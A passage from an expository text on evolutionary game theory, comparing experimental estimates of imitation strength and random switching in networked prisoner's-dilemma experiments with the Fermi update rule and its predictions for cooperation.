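The table puts the laboratory estimates on a common scale by measuring payoffs in units of the cost of cooperating with one neighbour. The largest possible payoff difference was 16 of these units in the German experiment and 24 in the Belgian one. The 2012 rows leave out the random switching.

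| Fit | Switching at equal payoffs | β | β times the largest Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, one curve for everyone | 50% (assumed) | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| 2010, cooperators | 53% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 2010, defectors | 31% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 2012, fixed neighbours | 39% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 2012, changing neighbours | 37% | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| 2020, payoffs visible | 29% | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 2020, payoffs hidden | 29% | 0.03 | 0.6 |

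Most estimates of switching at equal payoffs are below one half, but they do not measure the same thing as the half in the Fermi rule. In the model, a player first draws a random neighbour, who may already share its strategy, whereas the experimenters always used a neighbour with the other strategy. If 27% of players cooperate and are scattered at random, a cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour has an average of 2.9 and would switch 37% of the time under neutral drift. A defector with at least one cooperating neighbour has an average of 1.5 and would switch 19% of the time. Defectors in the German experiment may have switched less often than cooperators partly because fewer of their neighbours had chosen the other action.

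If the difference between the two groups is real, it matters more than a switching probability below one half. Inertia shared by everyone mainly rescales β. But if, at equal payoffs, cooperators switch 53% of the time and defectors 31%, the constant terms no longer cancel and defection spreads. At β = 1.20 per euro, this bias is as large as the effect of a 36-cent payoff difference.

The slopes are small enough that the straight line stays close to the Fermi function for most comparisons. With β = 1.20 and a difference of €0.80, typical for a cooperator in the calculation above, the line gives a 74% chance of switching and the Fermi function 72%. At the largest difference, €1.60, the line gives 98% and the Fermi function 87%.

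The network equation also requires pairs to settle before cooperation changes much. The 2010 paper warns that its β may be too high for results that assume weak selection. On a large network with four neighbours per player and β = 0.12 per unit of cost, the equation predicts that cooperation falls from 50% to 35% in the time that pairs need to settle. With the 0.038 that visible payoffs added in Brussels, it would fall only to 45%. Whether people are in the weak-selection regime therefore depends on how much of the measured slope is due to copying.

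Spontaneous switching changes the predictions more than either of these. A player that chose its action by tossing a coin in half of all updates would have a 25% chance of switching when all its neighbours agreed with it. If players did this and otherwise copied a neighbour at random, the difference between the share of cooperators around a cooperator and around a defector would shrink from 33 percentage points to 9 on a large network without short loops. With the 15% chance of switching estimated for the final round, the difference would be 14 points. Most of the clustering through which a network affects the outcome would disappear.

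*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, likewise suggests that exploration prevented cooperation from spreading through neighbourhoods in the time that experiments can cover. In the 2012 simulations, the fitted Fermi rule with random switching gave the same level of cooperation whether neighbours were fixed or changing, even on a lattice of 10,000 players. A fixed lattice helped cooperation only under the simulated rule in which players always copied the best neighbour and never explored, though other payoffs might change this.

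With spontaneous switching, no strategy can take over permanently, so the long-run mixture is more informative than fixation probabilities. In a large well-mixed population with the German payoffs, β = 1.20 and strategies chosen by coin toss in half of all updates, cooperation would settle at 44% instead of dying out. The students cooperated much less, so copying at the measured strength plus unbiased random switching does not explain their behaviour. They must also have leaned towards defection, as people would if they considered their own payoffs or reacted to neighbours who had stopped cooperating.
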